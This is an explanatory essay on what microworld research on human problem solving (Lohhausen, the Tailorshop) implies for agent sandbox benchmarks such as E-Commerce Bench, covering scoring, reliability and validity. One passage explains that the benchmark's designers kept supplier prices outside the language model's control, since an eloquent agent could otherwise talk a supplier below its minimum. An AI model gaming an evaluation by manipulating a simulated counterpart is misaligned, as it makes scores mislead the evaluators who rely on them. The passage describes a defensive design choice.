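# What microworld research on human problem solving implies for evaluating autonomous AI agents

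## Microworlds and agent sandboxes

A microworld is a computer simulation of interconnected, changing variables that a participant must explore and control. Psychologists have built microworlds since the 1970s, putting people in charge of towns, factories, forests and fire brigades to watch them plan. In all of them, the participant looks up information and makes decisions, the program carries out the decisions and computes the next state, and the participant decides again. In WinFire, one of two microworlds in the study *Oh no, the forest is burning!*, the participant commands a fire brigade with trucks and helicopters and has to save three cities and a forest from approaching fires.

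AI developers now test agents in much the same loop. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, together with the software that runs it, called the harness. The harness gives the model its tools and memory and limits the number of steps. In a sandbox evaluation, the agent acts in a simulated or isolated environment and is scored on the results. Some sandboxes are business simulations that resemble the psychologists' factories and use a similar scoring rule, which rewards the largest company value after a simulated year. Psychologists have argued for decades about what such scores measure, and much of that argument also applies to AI agents that run simulated companies.

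### Six features of complex problems

The designers of the early microworlds wanted to bring a certain kind of everyday problem into the laboratory. *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* (Süß and Kretzschmar, 2018) lists six features of such problems. They are complex, so the person must keep many aspects in view at once. These aspects are interconnected, and changing one affects others. Some of the relevant information is hidden. The situation changes even when the person does nothing. There are several goals, which may conflict. The goals are also vague, so the person has to work out what would count as success.

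Joachim Funke, a Heidelberg psychologist who has worked on microworlds since the 1980s, describes some of these in more detail in *Solving Complex Problems* (Funke, 1991). He writes that information can be hidden because the person sees only symptoms and must infer the underlying state, or because every value is open to inspection but there are far too many to inspect. His example of conflicting goals is a manager who wants to make a lot of money but has to pay high wages to find good workers.

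The lists differ slightly between authors. Funke's chapter includes delayed effects instead of the vague goals in Süß and Kretzschmar's list. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, list only five features and omit vague goals. Delayed effects, like side effects and change without action, are part of a microworld's dynamics, the rules by which it changes.

Very little arithmetic is enough to produce some of these features. In SINUS, a small system that Funke's chapter describes, the person influences populations of invented creatures on a distant planet. Two of its three equations are:

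Schmorken next round = Schmorken now + 3 × Raskeln + 0.2 × Sisen now

Sisen next round = 0.9 × Sisen now + 2 × Mukern + 0.5 × Raskeln

The person sets the numbers of Raskeln and Mukern and tries to bring the other creatures to target numbers. Suppose there are 100 Sisen and the person does nothing. A round later there are 90 Sisen and 20 more Schmorken, and a round after that there are 81 Sisen and another 18 Schmorken. Suppose the person then adds 10 Raskeln to get more Schmorken. This adds 30 Schmorken at once, but it also produces 5 extra Sisen, which add more Schmorken in later rounds. The person sees the populations and has to discover the equations by trying things out.

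### Lohhausen and the case against intelligence tests

Before the 1970s, research on problem solving relied mostly on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves discs between pegs under fixed rules. Dörner and Funke trace the change to disappointment with the General Problem Solver, an early computer program intended to solve any problem that can be written in well-formed formulas. The program could handle only well-defined problems, which have a precise goal and a clear set of permitted moves. Correcting a false matchstick equation by moving one stick is well defined, but settling a political conflict is not, because the parties do not agree on what a settlement would look like.

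Dietrich Dörner, then at the University of Giessen, and his colleagues raised a similar complaint against intelligence tests. A test item is static, shows the test taker everything relevant, and has one right answer. Dörner's group argued that hardly anything in a mayor's or a manager's day is like that, and they spoke dismissively of "test intelligence". According to Funke's chapter, a complex problem, unlike a test item, requires people to derive their own objectives and look for information. Dörner called the missing ability operative intelligence, a term that covers flexibility, foresight, circumspection and systematic behaviour, as Funke (2009) summarises it in *Complex problem solving*.

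This argument is about what tests contain, and it doesn't settle what their scores predict or measure. A test can predict who will do a job well without resembling the job, and the score on a realistic simulation of a town can reflect something other than the ability to govern one. Süß and Kretzschmar make the second point against the pioneers, who in their view proposed a new ability without evidence that scores from different simulations agree or that they predict anything outside the laboratory.

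The most famous of the early simulations was Lohhausen, a small town with more than 2,000 variables. Dörner's group made each of 48 participants its mayor for ten simulated years, played in eight two-hour sessions. The group told participants to "take care of the future prosperity of the town" in the short and long term, but left them to decide what prosperity consisted of.

The program took only numbers, so the experimenter had to turn decisions into input. Funke (2010), in *Lohhausen*, published the experimenter's manual, which he had received from Dörner in 1984, and it shows how this was done. To take 20,000 marks out of the town's funds, for example, the experimenter typed the matrix, row and column of that variable (2, 2, 5) and then −20,000. A catalogue listed possible measures by area of town life, from the bank and housing to schools and tourism, with their costs and delays. A new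 post for a bank clerk cost 10,000 marks and took half a year to set up, while a change in interest rates took effect at once. Information could also cost money. For 500,000 marks and half a year's wait, the mayor could have consultants look into the bank. The experimenter then produced a letter from the consultants, whose recommendations included a noticeable pay rise for the bank's managers.

The instruction was so open that there was no obvious way to score performance, so Dörner's group combined objective figures and subjective judgements into a single "General Quality Criterion" and used it to separate good mayors from poor ones. But in a later paper Dörner mocked the habit of reducing a long record of questions and decisions to one number too early, calling it *quantificatio praecox*. He recommended studying the record itself: what people asked about, where they intervened, how strongly,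 and in what order.

Later designers moved away from towns with thousands of variables, partly to get better measurements. Süß and Kretzschmar distinguish three families of simulation:

- Realistic simulations, or classical microworlds, have many variables and a story from real life, as Lohhausen does.
- Artificial-world simulations also have many variables but an invented setting, so that prior knowledge helps less; the forestry simulation FSYS has made-up names for its trees and pests.
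- Minimal complex systems are tests made of many short, small simulations with a few variables each, such as MicroDYN.

### The Tailorshop: twelve months in a shirt factory

In the Tailorshop, a person manages a small shirt factory for twelve simulated months. Dörner programmed it, and the first papers about it appeared in 1981. In a 2009 article, Funke calls it the *Drosophila* of problem-solving research, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in so many experiments. The standard version has 24 variables. Süß and Kretzschmar used an extended version with 27, where the person sets 10 and the program computes the other 17.

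Funke describes ten controls: the number of workers, the number of machines, raw material, salaries, social security contributions, maintenance, advertising, the location of the shop, the delivery van and the price of a shirt. Machines, workers, pay, contributions and maintenance determine how many shirts the factory makes. Price, advertising, vans and location affect demand, but the factory cannot sell more shirts than it has made. A manager who advertises heavily with too few machines pays for demand that the factory cannot meet.

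Each month, the participant reads a report on the state of the business, chooses new values for any of the ten controls from menus on the same screen, and starts the month. The program then calculates and shows the new state. Most decisions take effect the following month, but demand takes a month longer to respond, so a decision made in March to change demand affects it in May. Production, demand and the price of raw material also fluctuate within set limits, but every participant gets the same sequence of random numbers, so no one has better luck than anyone else.

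In the experiment that Süß and Kretzschmar report, 137 Berlin high-school students received detailed instructions, went through two practice months with the experimenter, and then completed two runs of about 50 minutes each. A run is one complete pass through a simulation, from the starting state to the final score. Each run began with a different factory and different economic conditions. The raw score was total assets after the twelfth month. Because these scores were very unevenly distributed, the researchers converted them into ranks and combined each student's ranks from the two runs. A student who finished a run far ahead of the next best therefore gained no more than one who finished just ahead.

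The instructions determine how vague the goal is. *The Tailorshop Simulation*, Heidelberg University's download page for the program, gives the aim as leading the company "as successfully as possible". Someone could reasonably take that to include keeping workers contented, and score lower for pursuing that when the researchers count only assets. Süß and Kretzschmar think either kind of goal has a drawback. With a vague goal, the score may measure success at something the person was not trying to do, while a precise goal makes everyone's results comparable but removes a feature that made the simulation resemble real problems.

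### E-Commerce Bench: a year of online trading

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the agent test closest to the Tailorshop in its scoring. Alibaba's Qwen team published it in August 2026 with colleagues from the company's online marketplaces and a Hong Kong university. It gives an agent ¥100,000, a merchant account on a simulated Chinese marketplace and the calendar year 2026 in which to trade. The agent may run up to four stores at a time, each of a different type, and chooses among 6,886 products and 576 suppliers. The test belongs to a line of business simulations that began with Vending-Bench, in which the agent runs a vending machine.

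The agent receives one long message with the rules and the task, then learns about its business through the replies to its tool calls, without a screen that shows all the variables. It has 18 tools, and nearly all of them take simulated time out of a 600-minute working day. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes, opening a store takes 60, and messaging suppliers takes 30, whether the message goes to one of them or to ten. Checking the balance, the warehouse and one store every morning would take more than 18 working days over the year. When the agent moves on to the next day, it gets the date and time, the news, a warning if the bank balance no longer covers the day's running costs, and a note on how much text it has left before the harness starts deleting, but it has to request any other information.

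To earn money, the agent goes through a sequence of steps:

1. It looks up which types of store and which categories sell, and opens a store.
2. It finds suppliers and bargains with them in written messages. The full price leaves the bank account as soon as the two sides agree.
3. When the goods arrive, it lists them in the store and sets prices.
4. Each morning at eight the program charges the day's costs and then works out the previous day's sales. The agent has two days to ship an order before the program cancels it.
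5. The revenue from a shipped order, less commission, sits in escrow for nine days and then moves to a wallet on the platform. It reaches the bank account, from which the agent pays its costs, only when the agent withdraws it.

Fan and colleagues follow an order of 40 accessories through these steps. The agent pays ¥2,447 on the day of purchase and receives the first cash from the order on day 16. An agent can therefore sell at a profit and still run out of cash. If its bank account stays below zero for ten consecutive days, the run ends in bankruptcy.

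Sales follow a fixed formula. Each product starts from a base level of demand for its category and type of store, which the program multiplies by six factors: the response to the price, the day of the week, any promotion, the season, events such as storms, and the store's reputation. The program then applies two limits, one for the category and one for the store, because customers will buy only so many similar goods. For one accessory on a Saturday during a promotion, expected demand was about 128 units before the limits and 9 after them. The agent never sees the formula. It can look up a reference price for each product and a rough label for a category's margin, but must infer the rest from its own sales.

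Suppliers also hide information. One opens at ¥149.81 for an item with a reference price of ¥199.75 and would go as low as ¥101.27, a figure the agent never learns. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are dishonest and overcharge, deliver too little or send defective goods. A bargaining program sets every supplier's prices and decides when to accept or walk away, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. The language model is a simulated user, meaning that it plays a person the agent deals with, but it has no control over money. The designers separated the two roles because an eloquent agent might talk a supplier run entirely by a language model into selling below its own minimum, and the test would then reward that kind of persuasion instead of trading.

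A year of tool replies is far more text than a model can process at once. The harness allows 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) and begins deleting the oldest exchanges when the count reaches 120,000. To keep information about a price or a dishonest supplier for longer, the agent must save it in a store of at most 20 notes. A person in the Tailorshop has to remember only twelve simulated months.

The main score is total assets at the end of the year, which is the sum of the bank account, the wallet and the money still in escrow. In the task message, however, the designers told the agent that only the final balance of the bank account and wallet counted. An agent that took this literally would stop shipping about nine days before the end of December, because it pays shipping costs immediately and the revenue would not reach the wallet in time. It would lose points, because money in escrow counts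 toward the main score. Even a goal stated in yuan can therefore differ from the goal that is scored, which is the difficulty that Süß and Kretzschmar describe for vague instructions.

Fan and colleagues record six further measures because a single total can hide where a model is weak, a concern similar to Dörner's. The measures are bargaining, fraud avoidance, solvency, profit per tool call, returns caused by the agent's own pricing, and learning from repeat purchases.

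### The two designs side by side

The main parts of the two simulations correspond as follows.

| | Tailorshop | E-Commerce Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Manager of a shirt factory | Merchant with up to four online stores |
| Simulated time | 12 months, one round of decisions each | 365 days of 600 working minutes |
| Controls | 10 variables, set from menus | 18 tools, nearly all with a cost in minutes |
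| View | All variables on one screen | Text replies to the agent's own calls |
| Hidden | The equations | Demand formula, suppliers' lowest prices, supplier honesty |
| Delay | One month; two for demand | Nine days from shipping to wallet, then a withdrawal |
| Chance | Same random numbers for everyone | Same random seed for every run; suppliers' wording varies |
| Score | Total assets after month 12 | Bank, wallet and escrow at the end of the year |

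E-Commerce Bench clearly has five of the six features. The whole business is interconnected, for instance: slow shipping saves freight costs but leads to more returns, returns damage the store's reputation, and a poor reputation lowers demand. Goals also conflict, since cash held in reserve to avoid bankruptcy can't be spent on stock. The missing feature is vagueness, because the designers fixed the aim in advance.

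The newer simulation, E-Commerce Bench, is closer to real management than the Tailorshop in one respect, because its agent has to bargain. Süß and Kretzschmar concede that executives spend more than 80 per cent of their time talking to people, which participants never do in the Tailorshop.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a test by a few properties that a driving test can illustrate. Imagine that a hundred learners take the test on Monday and again on Thursday, with marks out of 100. If the good drivers come out near the top both times, the marks are reliable. If the order on Thursday has little to do with the order on Monday, then traffic, nerves or the examiner's mood produced most of the differences. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects stable differences between test takers and not chance:

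reliability = stable variation ÷ (stable variation + chance variation)

A value of 1 means that chance plays no part, and at 0 the marks are a lottery.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Suppose a driving examiner always uses the same few streets. Learners who live nearby would do well each time they took the test, so their marks could be highly reliable and still reflect knowledge of the neighbourhood more than driving skill. Criterion validity is the correlation between the score and an outcome outside the test, such as the number of accidents in the following five years.

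All three apply to the simulated companies. For the Tailorshop, reliability concerns whether a student who does well with one shirt factory also does well with another. Funke's 2009 article identifies a weakness here, since a large simulation amounts to a test with a single, very long item, and one early mistake can affect everything after it. Fan and colleagues ran each model through the identical year five times. This shows how much an agent's results vary when the world stays the same, but not whether the agents would finish in the same order in a different year with other products and suppliers.

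Construct validity concerns what the assets reflect. In the Tailorshop, they might reflect planning or the student's prior knowledge of economics. In E-Commerce Bench, they might also reflect planning, or how well the model performs when the harness deletes its older exchanges. Criterion validity requires an outside measure, such as a supervisor's rating of a person's work or an agent's results in a real shop with real customers.

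## Theory: which findings about people can carry over to AI agents

Suppose students who finish near the top in one run of the Tailorshop often finish near the bottom in the next. Whether to expect the same of agents in E-Commerce Bench depends on the cause. If one early mistake can throw off the whole simulated year, an agent running a similar business faces the same risk. The students may instead have been tired by the second run, but fatigue has no obvious counterpart in software. If each run contains too few important decisions for luck to even out, the same pattern could appear whether people or agents make the decisions.

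A finding about people therefore supports a prediction about agents only together with an explanation of the finding. The explanations fall into three sorts:

- Some findings follow from the arithmetic of measurement. An average of many independent results is steadier than a single result, whoever produced them.
- Others belong to the simulation. If demand in a factory responds after two months, every manager of that factory has to wait two months.
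- The rest belong to human minds, which tire, lose interest and can hold only a few things at once in working memory.

The arithmetic should carry over to agents completely. Findings about a feature of a simulation should carry over to any agent test whose simulated world has that feature. Findings about human minds should not be applied to agents without separate evidence from agents.

### An example of each

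Setting more questions in an essay exam reduces the effect of luck in which questions come up. But if one examiner marks all the essays, more questions don't reduce the effect of that examiner's preference for a certain style. Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics (the science of psychological measurement) that dates from the 1970s, gives a way to split the variation in scores by source and calculate how much of it would disappear with more questions or more examiners.

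Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), with the harness in place of the examiner. Nine of the benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses each. Hardy and colleagues calculated that adding even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because more tasks cannot average out the advantage a model gets from a particular harness. The equations applied to agents unchanged, but their inputs had to come from agents because reliability depends on the group tested. A value from Berlin students therefore can't serve as an estimate for a group of language models.

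MicroDYN provides an example of a finding that is specific to the simulation. Schoppek and Fischer (2015), in *Complex problem solving—single ability or complex phenomenon?*, point out that most of its small systems have no side effects and that many do not change by themselves. When one does, the test taker controls it for only four steps, which is too short for the change to matter much. A quantity that grows by 10 per cent a step is up 46 per cent after four steps and 214 per cent after twelve. A high MicroDYN score is therefore weak evidence that a person can manage slow growth, and it would be equally weak evidence for an agent. Similarly, a two-week version of E-Commerce Bench could end before the first order brought in any cash, so it would show little about how a trader copes with the wait.

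A simulation leaves out the same things whether a person or an agent is using it, but what it includes may be hard for people and easy for agents, or the reverse. For example, the Tailorshop's variables are a lot for a student to keep in mind, but they would take up very little of the text that an agent can process at once.

The effect of working memory load on difficulty is the clearest example of a finding about human minds that may not carry over to agents. Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell (2017), in *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*, review studies of number series and picture puzzles, where this load contributes most to an item's difficulty. These puzzles typically involve no more than five rules and four elements, and there is no reason to expect an agent to start failing at the same point as people. People who process information quickly also tend to have high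 ability, but this pattern does not hold for language models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, observe that small models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent.

People and agents sometimes show the same pattern for different reasons. For example, both may make worse decisions late in a long session. A person may do so because of fatigue and an agent because the harness has deleted what the agent learned earlier, so a break would help only the person.

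Many findings mix the three sorts, and a correlation alone is not enough to separate them. Schoppek and Fischer show this with simulated people, each of whom could complete up to four mental processes. Motivation determined the chance of starting a process, intelligence determined the chance of finishing it, and the only other influence on performance was luck. Yet across 1,000 samples of 500 people, motivation and intelligence together explained only 17 per cent of the variation in performance. Someone who saw only that figure could conclude that performance depended mostly on something else. Many other combinations of processes would produce the same figure, so we cannot take a correlation found in students, subtract the part due to motivation, and apply the rest to agents.

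### How agents differ from people as test takers

Some differences make agents easier to study than people. A person who has run the shirt factory once remembers it the next time, but an agent can start again with no trace of the last run if the evaluators clear its notes. They can then change one rule of the simulated world and see how that affects the same test taker. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, count such experiments among the advantages of machine learning over psychology. Researchers can also reduce differences in prior knowledge by giving every model the same extra training on a task, which nobody could do with students' knowledge of economics.

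Evaluators can also insert parts of earlier runs into an agent's history, as if the agent had done that work itself. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) did this with agents working on simulated scientific problems in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. In tasks with a well-defined procedure, one or two successful steps were enough to improve results. In tasks such as identifying an unknown molecule, where the agent had to form and test hypotheses, only a nearly complete successful run helped.

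Rerunning a model does not add a test taker. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) handles this by weighting each of its 15 runs per model at one fifteenth, so its 375 rows of data count as a sample of 25. It is also not always clear what counts as one test taker. Wang and colleagues ask whether a model with a new persona in its prompt, or a later version of the same model, is still the same "person".

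There are also few models, and many are related. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many built on a handful of others. Researchers have no agreed population of models from which to draw a random sample. Estimates based on few models can be almost useless. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of a combined safety score from five models at 0.251, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

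A larger sample does not solve the problem if the models come from different dates. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a leaderboard of 421 model configurations, each a model at one setting for how much it reasons. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main quantity underlying their scores. Similarly, if psychologists tested children aged five to fifteen, reading, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate, mostly because older children do better at all three. So a correlation between two agent tests across several years of models is weak evidence that the tests measure the same ability. Developers can also train a model on the test environment itself, giving it far more practice than any student could get.

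Agents also differ from people because the harness handles some functions, such as memory, that human test takers handle themselves. In E-Commerce Bench, the model writes the notes, but the harness limits their number and deletes old exchanges, so a result about an agent's "memory" reflects both the model and the harness.

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that it often matters more than the model on long tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent with one harness and 55.4 per cent with another, while six leading models using the first harness were only 4.9 points apart. In more than 25,000 runs, however, Ríos-García and colleagues found that the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained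 variation and the harness for 1.5 per cent. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also found that the range of differences between models was 5.2 times as wide as the range between harnesses.

These results can all be right, because the share of variation due to the harness depends on which models and harnesses researchers compare. Ríos-García and colleagues used three models of very unequal strength and two common harnesses. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to leading models of similar strength, where the harness can more easily change the ranking. Chance may also explain part of the reported harness effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on the same 15 tasks, but single-trial noise was about half as large, at 0.133.

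When Hardy and colleagues treated each combination of model and harness as the test taker, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 across benchmarks. For the models alone, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. A company using a ranking to choose a finished product can rely on the first range, but the second applies to a claim that one model plans better than another.

Finally, psychologists usually want to compare people, whereas AI evaluators often want to know whether an agent can do something at all. Psychologists' reliability coefficients reflect how well a test distinguishes between those who take it, so they can be low even when it is clear whether the agents can do the task. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a coefficient of only 0.60 for one safety measure. The raters agreed well enough, but the coefficient was low because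 nearly all the models scored close to the maximum.

The reverse also happens. A harder simulated economy could bankrupt every agent without changing their ranking, and that would change the answer to "can it run a shop?"

Saying that an agent "can" do a task may mean that it succeeds at least once or that it succeeds every time. An agent that succeeds in half of its attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a 3 per cent chance of succeeding in all five. One success may be enough for someone worried about a dangerous capability, but not for someone handing a business over to the agent. Failure is harder to interpret, since the same model might succeed with another harness.

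### An underlying ability or a sum of achievements

If an agent finishes the year in E-Commerce Bench with ¥300,000, that figure might reflect a single ability, such as skill in managing complex systems, which would also show up in other simulations. Or it might only be the combined result of separate achievements, such as getting some good bargains, buying from few dishonest suppliers, and keeping enough cash in the bank.

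Psychometricians call a score reflective if an underlying ability causes the test results. Kyllonen and colleagues give the example of reasoning ability. Researchers inferred that it exists because people who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others. If the same ability causes all these results, it should matter little which reasoning tests researchers use. A score is formative if its parts define what it stands for. Socio-economic status, for example, is a weighted sum of income, education and occupation. No hidden "status" causes all three, so leaving out income would change what the term means.

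Greiff and Martin (2014), in *What you see is what you (don't) get*, treat complex problem solving as an underlying attribute that is separate from any particular test of it. Schoppek and Fischer instead regard it as a competency, a set of knowledge and skills that need not correlate with each other, and would use a greater variety of tests to cover it. The history of the term supports their view. Kyllonen and colleagues point out that the term began as a label for a group of tasks and did not come from a pattern of correlations.

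Birney and Beckmann (2022), in *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility*, distinguish formative scores whose parts all belong to one clearly defined concept from composites, whose parts do not. They count 13 components in one definition of complex problem solving and think it looks like a composite. In their view, a composite can be useful for prediction but does not measure or explain anything.

For the agent with ¥300,000, the two readings have different consequences:

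| | Assets reflect one ability | Assets are a composite |
|---|---|---|
| A second agent also earns ¥300,000 | The two have about the same ability | They may have quite different strengths |
| Designers remove the dishonest suppliers | The score still stands for the same ability | The score stands for something else |
| The agents move to another business simulation | Their order should stay the same, apart from chance | Their order may change |
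| A company uses the score to choose an agent for a real shop | It should help wherever the ability matters | It helps if the shop rewards a similar mix of achievements |

The reflective reading requires correlations between tests, but such correlations do not prove it. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Zhu, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found an average correlation of 0.73 among twelve tests across 591 models. Zhu's own analysis found one dominant factor, meaning a single hidden quantity that would account for most of what the benchmarks have in common. Sühr and colleagues suggest that this quantity might simply be the amount of computing used in training. Birney and Beckmann add that correlations also arise when different tasks draw on some of the same processes, without any single ability behind them.

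Zhu's results also show that a dominant factor can leave out information that helps predict scores. The four benchmarks of paid work and tool use formed no factor of their own, yet three factors predicted scores on them slightly better than a single average did, explaining 81 per cent of the variation instead of 77. This advantage held for the linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. An overall score therefore gives a fair idea of how strong a model is, but this is weak support for treating total assets in a business simulation as a measure of one ability. Until agents rank in the same order across different simulated businesses, it is safer to treat total assets as a composite of several abilities.

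### The dispute over psychometrics for AI

Wang and colleagues argue for psychometrics because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task that users will give it. If several tasks need spatial reasoning, it is more useful to measure spatial reasoning and use the result to predict performance on those tasks. Testing a task directly makes sense when the only question is whether a program can do that task, such as driving a car. Psychometrics also includes routine checks that AI evaluation often lacks. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4 per cent came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

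Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, offer a working example. They use item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each task from the pattern of successes and failures. In their version, the chance of success depends on a simple sum:

ability of the model + ability of the harness − difficulty of the task

Adding the estimates for a model and a harness predicted the results of combinations left out of the estimation better than a simple baseline did, as long as there were data on the model and the harness separately. The sum is exact only if a good harness helps every model equally, which cannot be quite right, because Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which adding a search tool reversed the ranking of two models. It is still a useful approximation, whether or not "ability" refers to anything real inside the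 model.

Wang and colleagues are less convincing when they say that high scores for communication and clinical reasoning would let evaluators confidently predict how well an AI would do as a medical assistant, without testing it on specific tasks. They would need evidence that an AI's scores predict its results in practice, and that evidence cannot come from human doctors.

Sühr and colleagues compare giving AI models tests designed for people to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Their main example is personality questionnaires, many of which include pairs of statements with opposite meanings. A model that always picks the same answer can therefore end up with an average near the middle of the scale, where many people also score. Researchers can't infer anything about the model's personality from that similarity.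 To justify comparing the scores, they would have to show measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same level of the trait would have the same chances of giving each answer.

The two camps partly agree. Wang and colleagues also warn against giving models tests designed for people, and Sühr and colleagues want AI evaluators to adopt psychometric standards. Both would keep the methods but check the tests again from scratch. Their main disagreement is over concepts. Sühr and colleagues would look for new concepts that describe how models differ from each other. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, would start with human concepts, because readers will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. He would then set out how reasoning should relate to other abilities, such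 as memory, and test whether those relations hold in models.

Freiesleben's proposal suits agent sandboxes well, because sandbox designers already use words such as "bargaining" and "learning". A person who can plan a year of trading can probably also plan a house move. If evaluators call an agent's total assets a measure of planning, readers will expect the agent to plan well in other tasks too, and the evaluators should test whether it does.

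## Repeated runs: how stable the scores are

Total assets can measure an ability such as planning only to the extent that the same test taker would get a similar result again. Psychologists have checked this for the Tailorshop by having people run the factory more than once.

### People who ran the factory twice

Süß and Kretzschmar report a correlation of 0.67 between the 137 Berlin students' results in the two shirt factories. If both runs measure the same thing equally well, this correlation is also the reliability of one run, so about two thirds of the variation in a single run's scores reflects stable differences between students and the rest is chance. At this correlation, a student who beats another in the first factory will lose to the same student in the second about a quarter of the time.

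Other studies found less stability. Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond IQ*, cite correlations of 0.37 to 0.62 between successive runs of the same simulation. The Berlin students had also worked with a slightly different version of the Tailorshop a year earlier, and their scores on the two versions correlated at 0.49. Their scores on reasoning tests were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.90.

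Danner and colleagues tested employees of companies around Heidelberg on the Tailorshop and a simulated space flight, 173 in the first round and 151 about five months later. The estimated reliability of the Tailorshop score was 0.52 in the first round and 0.42 in the second, while the space flight score's was 0.80 both times. The space flight score was the number of tasks solved out of 22, such as landing on a particular planet. The Tailorshop score was the number of months in which the company's value rose during one continuous run, so an early mistake could keep the value from rising in many later months.

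Tiredness or a bad mood might also make people's scores unstable. Danner and colleagues checked for this by testing whether a person's scores in the same round rose or fell together. They found no sign of it and concluded that fatigue and how people felt that day did not affect the scores. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the employees did the two simulations in separate sessions, and one bad afternoon on the shirt factory simulation would have looked like ordinary error. But fatigue should also have made the space flight scores unstable, and they were fairly stable. The more likely cause of the instability is the single long run, which an agent in a business simulation also has to complete.

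### What a second run adds

Averaging several runs lets some of the good and bad luck cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k runs, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of k runs = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For two runs of the Tailorshop, this is 2 × 0.67 ÷ (1 + 0.67), or 0.80. Four runs give 0.89 and five give 0.91. A common target for tests used in important decisions about people is 0.90, so the students would have needed five runs, or more than four hours at 50 minutes each. With the 0.52 found in Heidelberg, reaching that target would take nine runs.

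Süß and Kretzschmar combined their two runs for this reason. They also cite a 2002 study by Rigas, Carling and Brehmer that pooled repeated trials of a real-time firefighting simulation.

The formula holds only if the runs measure the same thing and luck in one run is independent of luck in the next. A person who learns from the first factory may break the first condition, so the formula is better suited to agents whose notes are cleared between runs than to people.

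### Twelve months are not twelve tests

Running the factory five times takes a lot of resources, but a single run contains twelve monthly results. If each month counted as a separate test item, one run might be enough. Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011) tried this in *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making* with 158 employees, apparently from the same group as in *Beyond IQ*.

They did not use the monthly company values themselves because each value depends on the one before. The value in May is the value in April plus the gain or loss in between, so a company that is rich in April will usually be rich in May. Instead, they recorded only whether the value rose or fell each month, leaving out the first month. They estimated the reliability of one month's result at 0.70. For eleven months, the Spearman-Brown formula then gives 11 × 0.70 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.70), or 0.96.

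That is far above the 0.52 and 0.42 from the repeated runs. Counting rises and falls removes the arithmetical link between the months, but early decisions still affect later results. A manager who finds a good price and the right number of workers early on may see the company grow every month without doing anything more, while one who buys too many machines may lose money every month. *When Less Is Less* (Funke, Fischer and Holt, 2017) describes an extreme case: a participant who sets up the company perfectly in the first month gets a perfect score for every later month while doing nothing. The participant deserves the high total, but the later months add no new evidence of ability.

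Funke and Holt had both helped produce the 0.96 estimate. In 2017 they criticised a different study, in which Greiff and colleagues had divided the months of a single run into three blocks and treated the blocks as separate measurements.

An inflated reliability also distorts correlations with other tests. Chance errors pull an observed correlation towards zero, and researchers often correct for this with the attenuation formula:

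corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

In the study of 158 employees, the number of months with growth correlated 0.31 with a test of figure puzzles, whose reliability was 0.85. If the Tailorshop's reliability is 0.96, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.31 ÷ √(0.96 × 0.85), or 0.34. If it is 0.52, the corrected correlation is 0.47. A researcher who assumes a reliability of 0.96 will underestimate how strongly running the factory is related to reasoning.

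Funke and colleagues think this happened in the study they criticise. That study found a correlation of only 0.24 between Tailorshop scores and reasoning after allowing for measurement error, while two other studies had found correlations of 0.76 and 0.86 with intelligence or reasoning. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is 6 per cent for the criticised study and 58 and 74 per cent for the other two.

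But the dependence between months can explain only part of this gap. If Greiff and colleagues' method treated the Tailorshop score as almost free of error when its reliability was about 0.5, a proper correction would raise 0.24 to about 0.34, still less than half of 0.76. Another difference between the studies is that the 0.86 from *Beyond IQ* concerns what the shirt factory and the space flight have in common, while the 0.24 concerns the shirt factory alone.

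### The same year of trading, five times

A year in E-Commerce Bench is also one long run in which early decisions affect everything that follows. The findings with people therefore predict that a single run will often give a misleading picture of an agent. Fan and colleagues ran each of 18 models through the same year five times, which provides enough data for a first check of this prediction.

Repeating the same year removes luck with customers and suppliers' prices, but runs can still differ because a language model usually generates text partly at random, and a small difference in January can grow into a large one by December. Qwen3.7-Max ended one run with ¥6,290 and another with ¥358,790. For nine of the 18 models, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a run from the model's average) was more than half the average.

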